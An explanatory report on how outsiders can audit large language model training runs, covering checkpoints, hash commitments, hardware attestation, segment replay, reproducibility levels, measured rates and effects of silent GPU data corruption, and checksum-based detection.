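# Silent hardware faults, nondeterminism and the auditability of large training runs

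## What does it take to check how a model was trained?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. To find those numbers, a developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text, using thousands of chips for weeks to adjust the weights a little at a time. Someone who has the finished weights can run and test the model, but cannot tell from them what text it was trained on, what code ran, or how much calculation (compute) the training took. A training audit tries to establish those facts. The trainer, who ran the training, gives an account of the run, and an outside auditor checks it.

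Customers and regulators largely took developers' accounts of how they trained their models on trust when Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set out the problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They wanted an auditor to be able to confirm how much data was used in total and whether it included, for example, texts on writing cyber-exploits. They also had in mind rival governments, which have less reason than most to trust each other's accounts.

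On a large cluster, the same inputs often don't give the same training result. Some chips silently miscalculate, the same code can give slightly different numbers each time it runs, and jobs crash and resume from saved states. If the same inputs always gave the same result, an auditor could check a training run fairly easily.

### One training step

Each training step updates the model's weights once, using one batch of text. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to follow, a version of the old GPT-2 model with about 128 million weights. Each batch holds 524,288 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly four times the length of Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

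The step starts with the forward pass. A graphics processor (GPU) runs the text through the layers of the model, which gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. A single number, the loss, measures how badly those predictions fit the actual text. In the backward pass, the GPU works back from the loss towards the first layer and computes a gradient for every weight, which describes how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The GPU in the example has room for only 32,768 tokens at a time, so a single GPU would have to run both passes sixteen times, adding up the gradients, before it could update the weights.

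With eight GPUs the work goes faster, because each holds its own copy of the model and handles only two of the sixteen portions. This produces eight different sets of gradients. An operation called all-reduce sums them and gives every GPU the same total. The optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, then updates the weights. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's free guide to training on GPU clusters, explains that the widely used optimizer Adam also keeps two running figures for each weight, a momentum and a variance. All eight GPUs apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. Step 5,000 starts from whatever step 4,999 produced, including any mistakes.

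Data parallelism gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch, so it works only while the model fits on one chip. Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive groups of layers on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. GPT-3's 96 layers, for example, could be spread over eight chips with twelve layers on each. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a single layer among several chips. Large runs usually combine these methods, and the combination, with the number of chips assigned to each method, is the run's layout. The layout matters to an auditor because, as *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) points out, data and tensor parallelism both split long sums into partial sums, one per chip. Changing the layout therefore changes the order in which the cluster adds the same numbers.

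### Checkpoints, hashes and commitments

Trainers save checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a machine fails. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, defines a checkpoint as the weights and optimizer state at a given step. To resume exactly where the run left off, the trainer also needs some other information, mostly about the data. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a small model specifically so that outsiders could audit it. They saved the number of documents consumed from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the random-number generator that picks the next source, and the text left over in the buffer.

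A segment is the stretch of training steps between two checkpoints. The training transcript consists of the checkpoints, data, code, settings and random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generators). The term comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying that large training runs follow agreed rules.

Transcripts are hard to share. Hugging Face's figures imply that each checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up several terabytes, and trainers generally regard the contents as trade secrets. A cryptographic hash helps with both problems. It turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string or work back from the string to the file. Publishing the hash of a checkpoint therefore commits the trainer to that file. The trainer can keep the file private and show it to an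 auditor a year later, and the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered it since the hash was published.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) links such commitments into a chain. Each record covers the batch of data and the weights and optimizer state before and after a step. A signature ties each record to the previous one, so a trainer who later removes or rewrites a step breaks the chain.

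Ordinary hashes cause much of the trouble in this field because they don't show how similar two inputs are. If two checkpoints differ only in the last bit of one weight, their hashes look as unrelated as those of two entirely different models.

### Reproducible, attested, replayed

Developers can make three rather different claims about a run, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

One requirement is that the run is reproducible, so that starting from the same ingredients gives the same model. Programmers call the strict version of this a reproducible build: any party who compiles the declared source code with the declared tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) wants AI developers to adopt the practice. This is difficult because, by Hatta's list, the result depends on more than the code, data and settings. It also depends on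 the random numbers drawn during the run, which vary with how the cluster scheduled its work, and on the software libraries, the type of GPU, its driver and the wiring between machines.

If an outsider rebuilds the model to the last bit, the declared data and code are enough to produce its weights, so undeclared documents cannot have shaped them. The outsider also learns how much compute the recipe takes, but cannot see other runs that the trainer did not disclose. The recipe must also constrain the starting weights. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer could otherwise invent a history with very little work, by declaring that training "started" from weights that were already finished.

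A developer may instead claim that the run is attested. An attestation is a signed statement, usually by hardware, of which software ran on which machine. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The processor hashes the code and configuration at launch and combines the hash with a fresh challenge from the outsider, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The outsider compares the hash with that of the approved software.

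That statement covers only the code, and only at launch. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends it to data. The system hashes the training dataset and the resulting model, adds the GPU's report on its own configuration, and has the processor sign all of it. An outsider can then conclude that this software, on this kind of machine, took in a dataset with one hash and produced a model with another. To know whether the dataset is acceptable, the outsider needs a trusted party who has examined it and can vouch for the hash. The attestation covers compute only on the machines that take part in it and gives no information about any other cluster.

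The outsider also takes on some new assumptions. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation still requires trust, now in the hardware vendor. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the processor and GPU work as described, and they exclude physical tampering and side channels (leaks through timing, for example). *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) warns that an attacker could swap the weights after the system has hashed them. A signature can also be valid when the arithmetic is wrong, because the approved software can run on a genuine chip that multiplies incorrectly.

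Replaying a run or proving it cryptographically would check the arithmetic itself. In a replay, the auditor picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, feeds in the recorded batches in the recorded order, and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes this as the alternative to repeating the whole run. With a cryptographic proof, the trainer would supply a mathematical certificate that the declared computation leads to the declared result, and the auditor would check it without rerunning even a segment. If it were a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor could do this without seeing the data.

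If a segment passes, the auditor can conclude that the declared batches and code lead from one checkpoint to the next, and can calculate the compute used from the number of steps and the sizes of the model and batch. With the data commitments of Liu and Sharma, the auditor can also check whether the trainer used or left out a particular document, such as a question from a test later used to evaluate the model. Segments that nobody replays remain a weakness. Choi and colleagues accept that any check using much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a false account that differs in only a few data points. Donaghy and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, because a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger.

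### How close is "the same"?

An exact comparison requires a repeated run to match the original bit for bit. Whether an auditor can expect a match depends on what changed between the two runs.

Run-to-run determinism means that repeating a computation with the same hardware, software and cluster layout gives identical bits. Layout invariance means the bits stay identical when the trainer divides the work differently among the chips. Cross-hardware reproducibility means they stay identical on different chip models, or on chips from different makers.

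A run can have run-to-run determinism but lack layout invariance. Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion weights, on two GPUs, and got the same result bit for bit when they repeated the run. Then they split the model across four GPUs, changing nothing else. Some of the model's next-token predictions changed before training began, and the loss followed a slightly different path during training. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of the company's training software, warns that a different number of GPUs, a different layout or a new library version can change the numbers even when all else is fixed. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a run can repeat exactly on its own GPU and still differ from an identical run on another GPU model.

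The level of reproducibility an auditor needs depends on the machines the auditor has. Someone with access to the trainer's own cluster, configured as it was during training, needs only run-to-run determinism. Someone with a few GPUs of the same type also needs layout invariance. A treaty inspector who trusts only their own chips probably needs cross-hardware reproducibility as well.

Researchers often use "reproducible" in a weaker sense. They call a run statistically reproducible if a second run of the same recipe gives a model with different weights but about the same loss and test scores. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI, which Hatta discusses, sets roughly this standard by requiring enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Statistical reproducibility is a sensible test of whether a training method works but a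 poor test of whether the trainer was honest, since a trainer who had slipped in a few undeclared documents would also have ended up with a model much like the one the declared recipe would produce.

### How an honest record fails

Take an honest trainer who records everything and publishes a hash of every checkpoint, and an auditor who replays segments and compares hashes.

Silent data corruption is a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error signal. Suppose one GPU among thousands multiplies two numbers incorrectly during a backward pass. All-reduce adds the bad gradient into the total, and every copy of the model takes the same slightly wrong update. Because the copies still agree, nothing looks wrong. *OpGuard*, a paper by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues on debugging large training runs, notes that such corruption may surface only much later. An auditor who replays the segment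 on a working chip gets the right product and therefore a different hash, even though the trainer's record accurately describes what the machines did.

Nondeterminism is when the same program, given the same inputs on healthy hardware, produces different output bits. In a typical case, many GPU threads add to one running total in whatever order they finish. The chip rounds after each addition, so a different order can change the last digit. If two runs produce different hashes for this reason, no chip is at fault and neither hash is the correct one. Two auditors could disagree with each other as well as with the trainer.

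Restarts also complicate the training record. Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint at step 10,000, a machine dies at step 10,450, and the trainer reloads the checkpoint and continues with the remaining machines. There are now two versions of steps 10,001 to 10,450, and only the second leads to the final model. The smaller cluster has a new layout and may also have new batches, because Donaghy and colleagues explain that ordinary data-loading software orders the text differently depending on the number of workers. An auditor who replays the segment with the original settings will use the wrong layout and may well process the documents in the wrong order.

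Because each step builds on the last, a single wrong bit early in the run can change every later hash if the auditor repeats the run from the beginning. If the auditor instead replays each segment from its recorded checkpoint, a one-off fault affects only one segment. An unrecorded change of layout at a restart can still cause mismatches in every later segment, and nondeterminism can cause them in any segment. The auditor can't tell from a mismatched hash whether one of these was the cause or the trainer secretly swapped in other data. To allow for small differences, the auditor needs the weights themselves and a tolerance, which is the largest difference between replayed and recorded weights that the auditor will accept.

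## How often do chips silently miscalculate, and what does that do to a model?

Google, Meta and ByteDance have each published figures on silent data corruption (SDC) in their large training runs. Their engineers detected a case every two days to two weeks, depending on the cluster. ByteDance, which investigated most thoroughly, found that most cases had no visible effect on training.

### Incidents per GPU-hour

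*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, gave an early estimate that SDC would affect training "every week or two". Google trained the largest of those models on its own TPUv4 chips in several data centres, but didn't publish how many chips it used, so outsiders can't work out a rate per chip.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights. Meta attributed six of the interruptions in that period to silent data corruption. The cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). That comes to about 21 million GPU-hours (54 × 24 × 16,384), or one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

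*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance used a detector called Aegis to check calculations while training continued. In 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three of the 18 led to a visible failure, such as a loss that turned into NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation).

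*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 678 unexpected interruptions in a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It classifies 37 of them, or 5.5%, as "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption". The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server had eight GPUs, the 678 interruptions occurred over about 57 million GPU-hours, or one interruption in that category per 1.5 million GPU-hours.

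A cluster of 10,000 GPUs gets through 240,000 GPU-hours a day, and one of 100,000 gets through 2.4 million. If the rate per GPU stays the same as clusters grow, the figures convert like this:

| Source | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident | Days between incidents, 10,000 GPUs | Days between incidents, 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 6 | 3.5 million | 14.7 | 1.5 |
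| Lei and colleagues, all incidents | 18 | 1.9 million | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Lei and colleagues, visible failures only | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 | 4.9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 37 | about 1.5 million | 6.4 | 0.6 |

An auditor who replays segments needs to know how many of them contain an incident. Salpekar and colleagues save a full checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so a segment lasts a little over half an hour. At ByteDance's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have an incident in roughly one segment out of 35, and a run on 10,000 GPUs in one out of 350. An auditor who replayed a few dozen segments of an honest run on the larger cluster should expect about one mismatch from faulty hardware alone, unless the trainer had caught the fault and redone the affected steps.

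### Why the true rates are probably higher

The rows of the table don't measure the same thing. Meta counted only errors that stopped the job, while ByteDance counted wrong results whether or not they disrupted the job. By Meta's standard, ByteDance had only three incidents, and its rate was about a third of Llama 3's. Meta's newer category is also broader than SDC because it includes NaNs, which can come from software or an unstable training recipe as well as from a bad chip. Hardware seems to be the main cause here, since engineers traced all 37 interruptions to just seven host machines.

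Another difficulty is that incidents aren't independent of each other. As those seven hosts show, one bad machine can cause several, and the rate falls once somebody removes it. Lei and colleagues found 13 incidents in the first half of their deployment and five in the second. A trainer who has spent a year removing defective GPUs will have a lower rate than one with a new cluster, and so will a trainer with stricter tests before deployment. Rates can also differ because trainers use different chips.

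Llama 3's rate is based on only six incidents, so it is uncertain. If incidents occur at random, the usual 95% range for Llama 3 is one per 1.6 million to one per 9.6 million GPU-hours, and the range for ByteDance's 18 incidents is one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million. These ranges overlap, so the two fleets may have the same underlying rate.

All the counts are lower bounds. Meta counted only problems that someone noticed and traced to a chip, an approach that would have missed most of ByteDance's incidents. ByteDance had five unnoticed incidents for every visible one. If that ratio had held for Llama 3, about 30 incidents would have gone unrecorded. This estimate is guesswork, and Aegis may have inflated the ratio by leading engineers to pull some GPUs before they could do visible damage. But Aegis also undercounts, because it checks only some operations and samples some of those.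 Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that it missed and say they can't rule out others.

### How a defective GPU behaves

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chip faults caused by defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear from long use. In the simplest case, a point in the circuit sticks at 0 or 1 whatever the input. A worn transistor may also be slow, so that its signal arrives after the clock tick at which the next part of the circuit reads it, and that part picks up a wrong value. This may happen only at certain voltages or clock speeds, so the chip gives correct results most of the time.

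Lei and colleagues reproduced every one of ByteDance's incidents on the GPU where it first occurred, although the time between repeats ranged from seconds to days. The incidents therefore don't look like the bit flips that cosmic rays can cause in a good chip. They also rebooted a GPU on which a diagnostic tool had found a memory fault. The GPU then passed every offline test, but the fault returned a month later.

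*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters in more detail. Ten had failed offline stress tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 were found when they disrupted live jobs.

Many of the faults appeared late. A quarter showed up in tests before deployment, another quarter in the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment. Once a GPU started miscalculating, it usually got worse. The vendor's analysis pointed to resistance in the computing circuits, which shifts gradually under heavy use. A long run can therefore start on a cluster that passes every test and end with several bad GPUs.

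The faults also depended on which kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU) was running. Four of the 23 GPUs first produced errors in matrix multiplication, four in a kernel for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network), three in attention, and the remaining twelve in six other kernels. Some GPUs produced errors in only one kernel.

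Zheng and colleagues tested several number formats on the four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. Each GPU failed in a 32-bit or 64-bit format, but all four got the two 16-bit formats right, probably because high-precision circuits are bigger and have more parts that can break. Training does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits, but four GPUs are only weak evidence that this arithmetic is safer. Lei and colleagues had a GPU whose matrix unit failed on a 16-bit multiplication, while the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units handled the same inputs correctly.

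Even the right kernel and format may not trigger the fault. Zheng and colleagues tested one GPU that multiplied 32-bit matrices wrongly only when the values lay within certain bands, and two others that failed across the whole range. The sizes of the errors also varied. On one GPU they averaged less than a thousandth, small enough for later operations to absorb.

A defective GPU may give wrong results only some of the time, even on the same workload. For each defective GPU, Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had first revealed the fault and measured how often the result was wrong. The error rate ranged from 100% on some GPUs down to 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million replays. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small language model, 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run differed from the rest. They traced the problem to matrix multiplication, ran that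 kernel 920,000 times, and estimated an error rate of two in a billion. The errors were large. Where the correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU returned something close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

This makes it hard for an honest trainer to explain a mismatch. The trainer may know which GPU did the disputed calculation, still have it, rerun the same step on it thousands of times, and get the right answer each time. The auditor would have no way to tell the trainer's explanation from a false excuse.

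The GPU's own instruments don't help identify defective chips either. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in clock frequencies, thermal readings, performance counters or hardware error reports. When they added monitoring code to the kernels, the error rate on two of the GPUs went down, probably because the extra code changed the timing.

ByteDance's two papers differ on whether GPU memory is a source of SDC. Zheng and colleagues rule it out in their cases because the memory has an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that normally let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. But Lei and colleagues found a GPU that saved a 32-bit number during the forward pass and read it back during the backward pass with one bit changed, and the ECC didn't react. This happened on one of the eight machines they examined closely, so memory may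 well be a minor source, but an auditor shouldn't assume that ECC rules it out.

### What the wrong numbers look like

Defective GPUs are hard to obtain because operators repair or replace them, so Tung, Huang and colleagues, working at NVIDIA, simulated them for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They reduced the circuit design of a data-centre GPU to two of its many processing blocks and forced single points in it to 0 or 1. They then ran 63 small test programs on the damaged design, which took over three million hours of simulation. About 25,000 combinations of fault and program gave silently wrong results, and another 28,000 hung or raised an error, so nearly half of the failures were silent.

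The silent failures produced some 600 million wrong values, of which 50.68% were zeros. A fault in the control circuits can stop a calculation from happening, and the output then keeps whatever was already in memory, which in these tests was zero. In a training job that reuses its memory, the same fault might leave an old number there. Another 48.31% of the wrong values were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1.01% were NaNs or infinities.

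Training software commonly checks for NaNs and infinities, but on these figures such a check would miss about 99% of wrong values. It would catch a larger share of incidents, because one faulty GPU can produce many wrong values and a single NaN among them triggers the check. ByteDance's three visible failures out of 18 are probably a better guide to that share.

The simulation also casts doubt on how researchers often imitate SDC, which is by flipping one random bit in a number. Fewer than 40% of the wrong values with flipped bits had just one flipped. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. Exponent bits flipped least often, apparently because the exponent circuits are simpler, so most of these errors change a number's digits but not its order of magnitude.

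Tung and colleagues simulated only circuit points stuck at 0 or 1, not the slow transistors that cause many intermittent faults. They argue that errors from both kinds of fault travel through the same circuits and should leave similar patterns. Evidence from a real GPU at ByteDance gives this some support. The simulated errors recurred at regular intervals in memory, and when Lei and colleagues mapped the wrong values in the output of the GPU's faulty matrix unit, they also found a regular grid, mostly with four wrong numbers in a row.

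### What a faulty machine does to a training run

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested what such errors do to a model, using 15 nodes (servers with several AI chips each) that a cloud provider had withdrawn for SDC. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail after use in training. The researchers paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both at once. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation and confirmed that all 15 healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference within a pair was due to SDC.

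Errors accumulate from one calculation to the next, so Ma and colleagues ran the comparison at three levels. They began with single submodules, the attention and feed-forward blocks that make up each layer. After every block, they compared the two outputs and replaced the faulty node's output with the healthy node's, so that each block started from correct inputs. Twelve of the 15 faulty nodes made errors in this setting. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from the forward pass through attention were wrong on average, while on most nodes fewer than one in 10,000 were. The errors came in bursts separated by long quiet stretches, and on one node some reached trillions of times the correct value.

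Next they looked at whole training steps. They let errors accumulate through the forward and backward passes, compared the faulty gradient g′ with the correct gradient g, and then reset the faulty node's weights to the correct ones before the next step. They measured the size of the error relative to the size of the correct gradient, ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖. The largest error in any step was 5.1% for the worst node and 0.8% for the median node.

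Finally, they let the faulty nodes train without correction. The nodes' pre-training loss curves were practically identical to the healthy node's, but their weights moved steadily away from its weights. One node made no errors until about step 450, and its weights matched the healthy node's exactly until then. After that, they quickly drifted away like the others.

The weights drifted at similar speeds on most nodes, although some nodes made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only start the drift. Training itself then widens it, because slightly different weights produce slightly different gradients, which make the weights differ more. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to how many errors occurred. An auditor who reran the whole training from the start and found a large difference at the end couldn't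 tell whether the cause was one bad multiplication, a million of them, or a changed training document.

Drift caused by SDC need not make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On the three sets with detailed results, models from most faulty nodes scored about as well as the one from the healthy node. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, they typically disagreed with the healthy node's model on about 5% of the answers. Shuffling the training data with a different random seed on a healthy node changed more of them, 6.7%.

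One node was an exception. Its loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy node's model got 91% right. Other faulty nodes had similar jumps halfway through fine-tuning, but their models had time to recover.

These experiments probably exaggerate the harm in one way, because the faulty node did all of the training. In a large run, its gradients would be averaged with those of many healthy nodes, which would dilute small errors but do little about a value a trillion times too large. The experiments may also understate the harm, because the constant comparisons slowed the chips down. One node that rarely made errors under block-by-block comparison made them at every step when it ran faster.

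### When errors turn into spikes and NaNs

The harm a faulty node does depends a good deal on the training settings. Later runs again compared twelve faulty nodes with healthy ones, at different learning rates (how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step). At a learning rate of 0.0005, the worst faulty node finished with a loss only 0.17% above the healthy node's, and some finished slightly below it. At 0.005, five nodes finished more than 0.5% worse, and training on one node diverged after a jump in the loss, even though the healthy node had its best result at this setting.

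The effect also depended on when the faulty nodes took over. When they started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, at the same high learning rate, the worst ended only 0.05% behind. Training seems to be most fragile early on, when the learning rate is still rising and small changes in the weights have large effects on the loss. But later training isn't always safe, because with different optimizer settings, nodes that took over at step 3,000 had repeated spikes in a stretch where the healthy node had none.

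Bigger models can expose faults that smaller ones don't. One node trained the standard model in these runs without error, but when given a model with wider layers, it produced enormous gradients and then NaNs. Skipping the steps with NaNs didn't stop the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. This suggests that neither a trainer nor an auditor can rule out faults in a cluster by running a small test model on it.

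Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately caused faults to see which ones do damage. They trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. Their software flipped a bit in one input to a chosen matrix-multiplication instruction just before the instruction ran and restored the original value just afterwards, so only the result of that calculation was wrong.

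Flipping mantissa bits or the sign bit made no measurable difference to the loss. Flipping the middle exponent bits raised the loss, and flipping the highest ones produced NaNs. Faults in the backward pass did far more damage than faults in the forward pass because they directly corrupt the gradients, which are then used to update the weights. But when the researchers compared individual kernels, the weights ended up different from those of the fault-free run whichever kernel had the fault, even when the loss was normal.

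Exponent bits flipped least often in the NVIDIA simulation, so most real bit flips ought to be harmless to the model's quality. We can't conclude the same about the zeros that made up half of the simulated errors, because Altenbernd and colleagues didn't test them.

They did find that one bad number can waste the work of a whole cluster. Trainers usually clip gradients to protect against sudden jumps. If the overall size of the gradient exceeds a threshold τ, the software shrinks the gradient to that threshold by multiplying it by τ divided by its size. If one corrupted value makes the size infinite, the software multiplies by τ/∞, which is zero, and the entire gradient becomes zero. In a large run, all-reduce would already have mixed the bad value into every GPU's total, so thousands of GPUs would lose their work for that step. The optimizer would still move the weights, using only the momentum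 left over from earlier steps.

Without gradient clipping, the outcome can be worse, because an enormous gradient can push Adam's running variance estimate to infinity. Adam divides each update by the square root of that estimate, so the updates become zero and the affected weights stop changing. Training stalled completely in one of the test runs.

Rare faults did little damage. With faults in one matrix multiplication at every step, the 60-million-weight model reached a loss of 7.38 after 1,000 steps, against 4.30 without faults. The loss was 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, 4.33 with faults in one out of a hundred, and 4.30 with faults in one out of a thousand. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, with a fault roughly every 100 steps in the most sensitive places, all three sizes of model ended up worse. The largest reached a loss of 3.34 instead of 3.26. On average, each fault set training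 back 30 to 40 steps. These are stress tests, as Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge. Even at ByteDance's rate, a 10,000-GPU run with 20-second steps would go about 35,000 steps between detected incidents, although a bad GPU may make many errors before anyone detects it.

Tyagi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 7,664 training runs, in which they inserted error patterns taken from a simulation of the H100's circuits. Models withstood infrequent faults, but faults in certain circuits and number formats made training diverge even at moderate rates.

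Some miscalculations in production clusters have had dramatic effects. Salpekar and colleagues describe a model with two trillion weights in which 32 neighbouring weights suddenly jumped by more than ten million. At ByteDance, a GPU miscounted the tokens to be sent to each part of a mixture-of-experts model, and the job crashed several lines of code later with a message about mismatched array shapes. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers usually suspect their own code in such cases and can spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

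### Why a normal loss curve proves little

Trainers often publish loss curves. A smooth curve shows that nothing catastrophic happened, but not that the arithmetic was right. The loss is an average over a whole batch of text, and many different sets of weights give the same value. It also varies from batch to batch for ordinary reasons, and this variation is enough to hide a small error.

Zheng and colleagues tested how corrupted calculations affect a model's loss. They changed 10% of the values in the model's calculations by 1% in one run and by 10% in another, far more corruption than most defective GPUs would cause. At first the loss differed from an uncorrupted run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. On GPUs that were actually defective, wrong values appeared in the model's internal calculations well before the loss showed any sign of a problem.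 By the time the loss spikes, the trainer may already have saved several corrupted checkpoints.

A loss spike doesn't prove there is a hardware fault, since healthy runs have them too. ByteDance's engineers restarted a job ten times from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, then spiked again in later runs at different steps. Only this irregularity led them to suspect a GPU, because a bug in the code would normally have appeared at the same point each time.

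Even a badly faulty machine may cause no spike. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, one node got about one in 200 of its forward attention values wrong on average, the second-highest rate of any node. Its loss curves in both pre-training and fine-tuning were the same as the healthy node's.

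## How are silent faults caught during a run, and how many are missed?

Most wrong results don't show up in the loss curve, so trainers need other ways to find faulty chips. They can test chips offline, check the arithmetic while training continues, or repeat a suspicious step and compare the results. Published detection rates for these methods are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many faulty chips a cluster contains.

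### Testing chips offline

An offline stress test takes a machine out of service and gives it heavy calculations with known answers. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that NVIDIA's diagnostic suite catches about 70% of faulty chips. Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, ran the vendor's diagnostics for hours on eight faulty machines and caught only two.

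The main reason for the gap is probably that the eight machines had passed strict stress tests before they joined the cluster. If a test catches 70 of 100 faulty GPUs, the other 30 go into service, and repeating the test on them will catch few. Chips that develop faults with age add to the number of faulty GPUs in service. Eight machines is also a small sample, and catching two of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 3% to 65%.

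Zheng and colleagues found similarly low detection rates for defective GPUs from ByteDance's production clusters. Hardware diagnostics caught 30%, and GPU-Burn, a common stress test, caught 20%. A tool that searches for the inputs most likely to expose a fault caught 37.5%.

Longer tests help only to a limited extent, because rare faults take many attempts to detect. If a calculation goes wrong with probability p each time, the chance of seeing at least one error in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. For a fault that appears once in a million attempts, that is about three million attempts, all using the kernel and range of values that trigger the fault.

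ByteDance therefore also has a test that resembles real training. On each machine, the test loads the same fixed weights into a small reference model, runs one training step on the same input, and compares the output bit for bit with the expected result. This didn't replace long stress tests. Wan and colleagues describe a GPU fault that affected only certain number formats and took more than eight hours of offline testing to find.

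### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check it. Let C = AB, and let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. The sum of row i of C is

Σⱼ Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ (Σⱼ Bₖⱼ).

A chip can check a matrix product C = AB by comparing the row sums of C with A(B**1**), where **1** is a vector of ones. The two should match because (AB)**1** = A(B**1**), and the chip can calculate A(B**1**) from A and the row sums of B, without using C. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 17 million.

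If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The check computes the same sums directly from A and B. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those gives 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of C adds up to 97 but the check still gives 93, and the difference of 4 reveals an error in that row.

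Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *ATTNChecker* that a second checksum can find the column containing the error. It multiplies the first column by 1 and the second by 2 before adding. The second row should give 43 + 2×50 = 143, but the faulty version gives 43 + 2×54 = 151, a difference of 8. Dividing 8 by the first checksum's difference of 4 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 4 from that entry corrects it.

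The simple checksum misses two errors in the same row if they cancel out, such as +4 and −4. The repair also fails if the wrong value is infinite or NaN, because the division no longer gives a column number. Liang and colleagues built a version for attention that handles these extreme values. It corrected all the extreme values they injected and added an average of 7% to training time. This version isn't designed for wrong numbers that look ordinary, which were far more common in NVIDIA's circuit simulation.

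### Why rounding hides small errors

In the example above, the two routes agree exactly because the numbers are small integers. In real training, they disagree slightly even on a healthy chip because each route rounds at different points. The trainer therefore needs a threshold for how much disagreement to accept. *V-ABFT* (2026), a paper on choosing this threshold, explains that it must be above the rounding noise but below the errors that matter.

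Training mostly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so a chip stores 300.7 as 300. The typical rounding error is about 0.6. In a row of 4,096 such numbers, the errors partly cancel but still typically add up to about 37. A fault that turned one 300 into 320 would shift the checksum by 20, which is too little to distinguish from rounding error.

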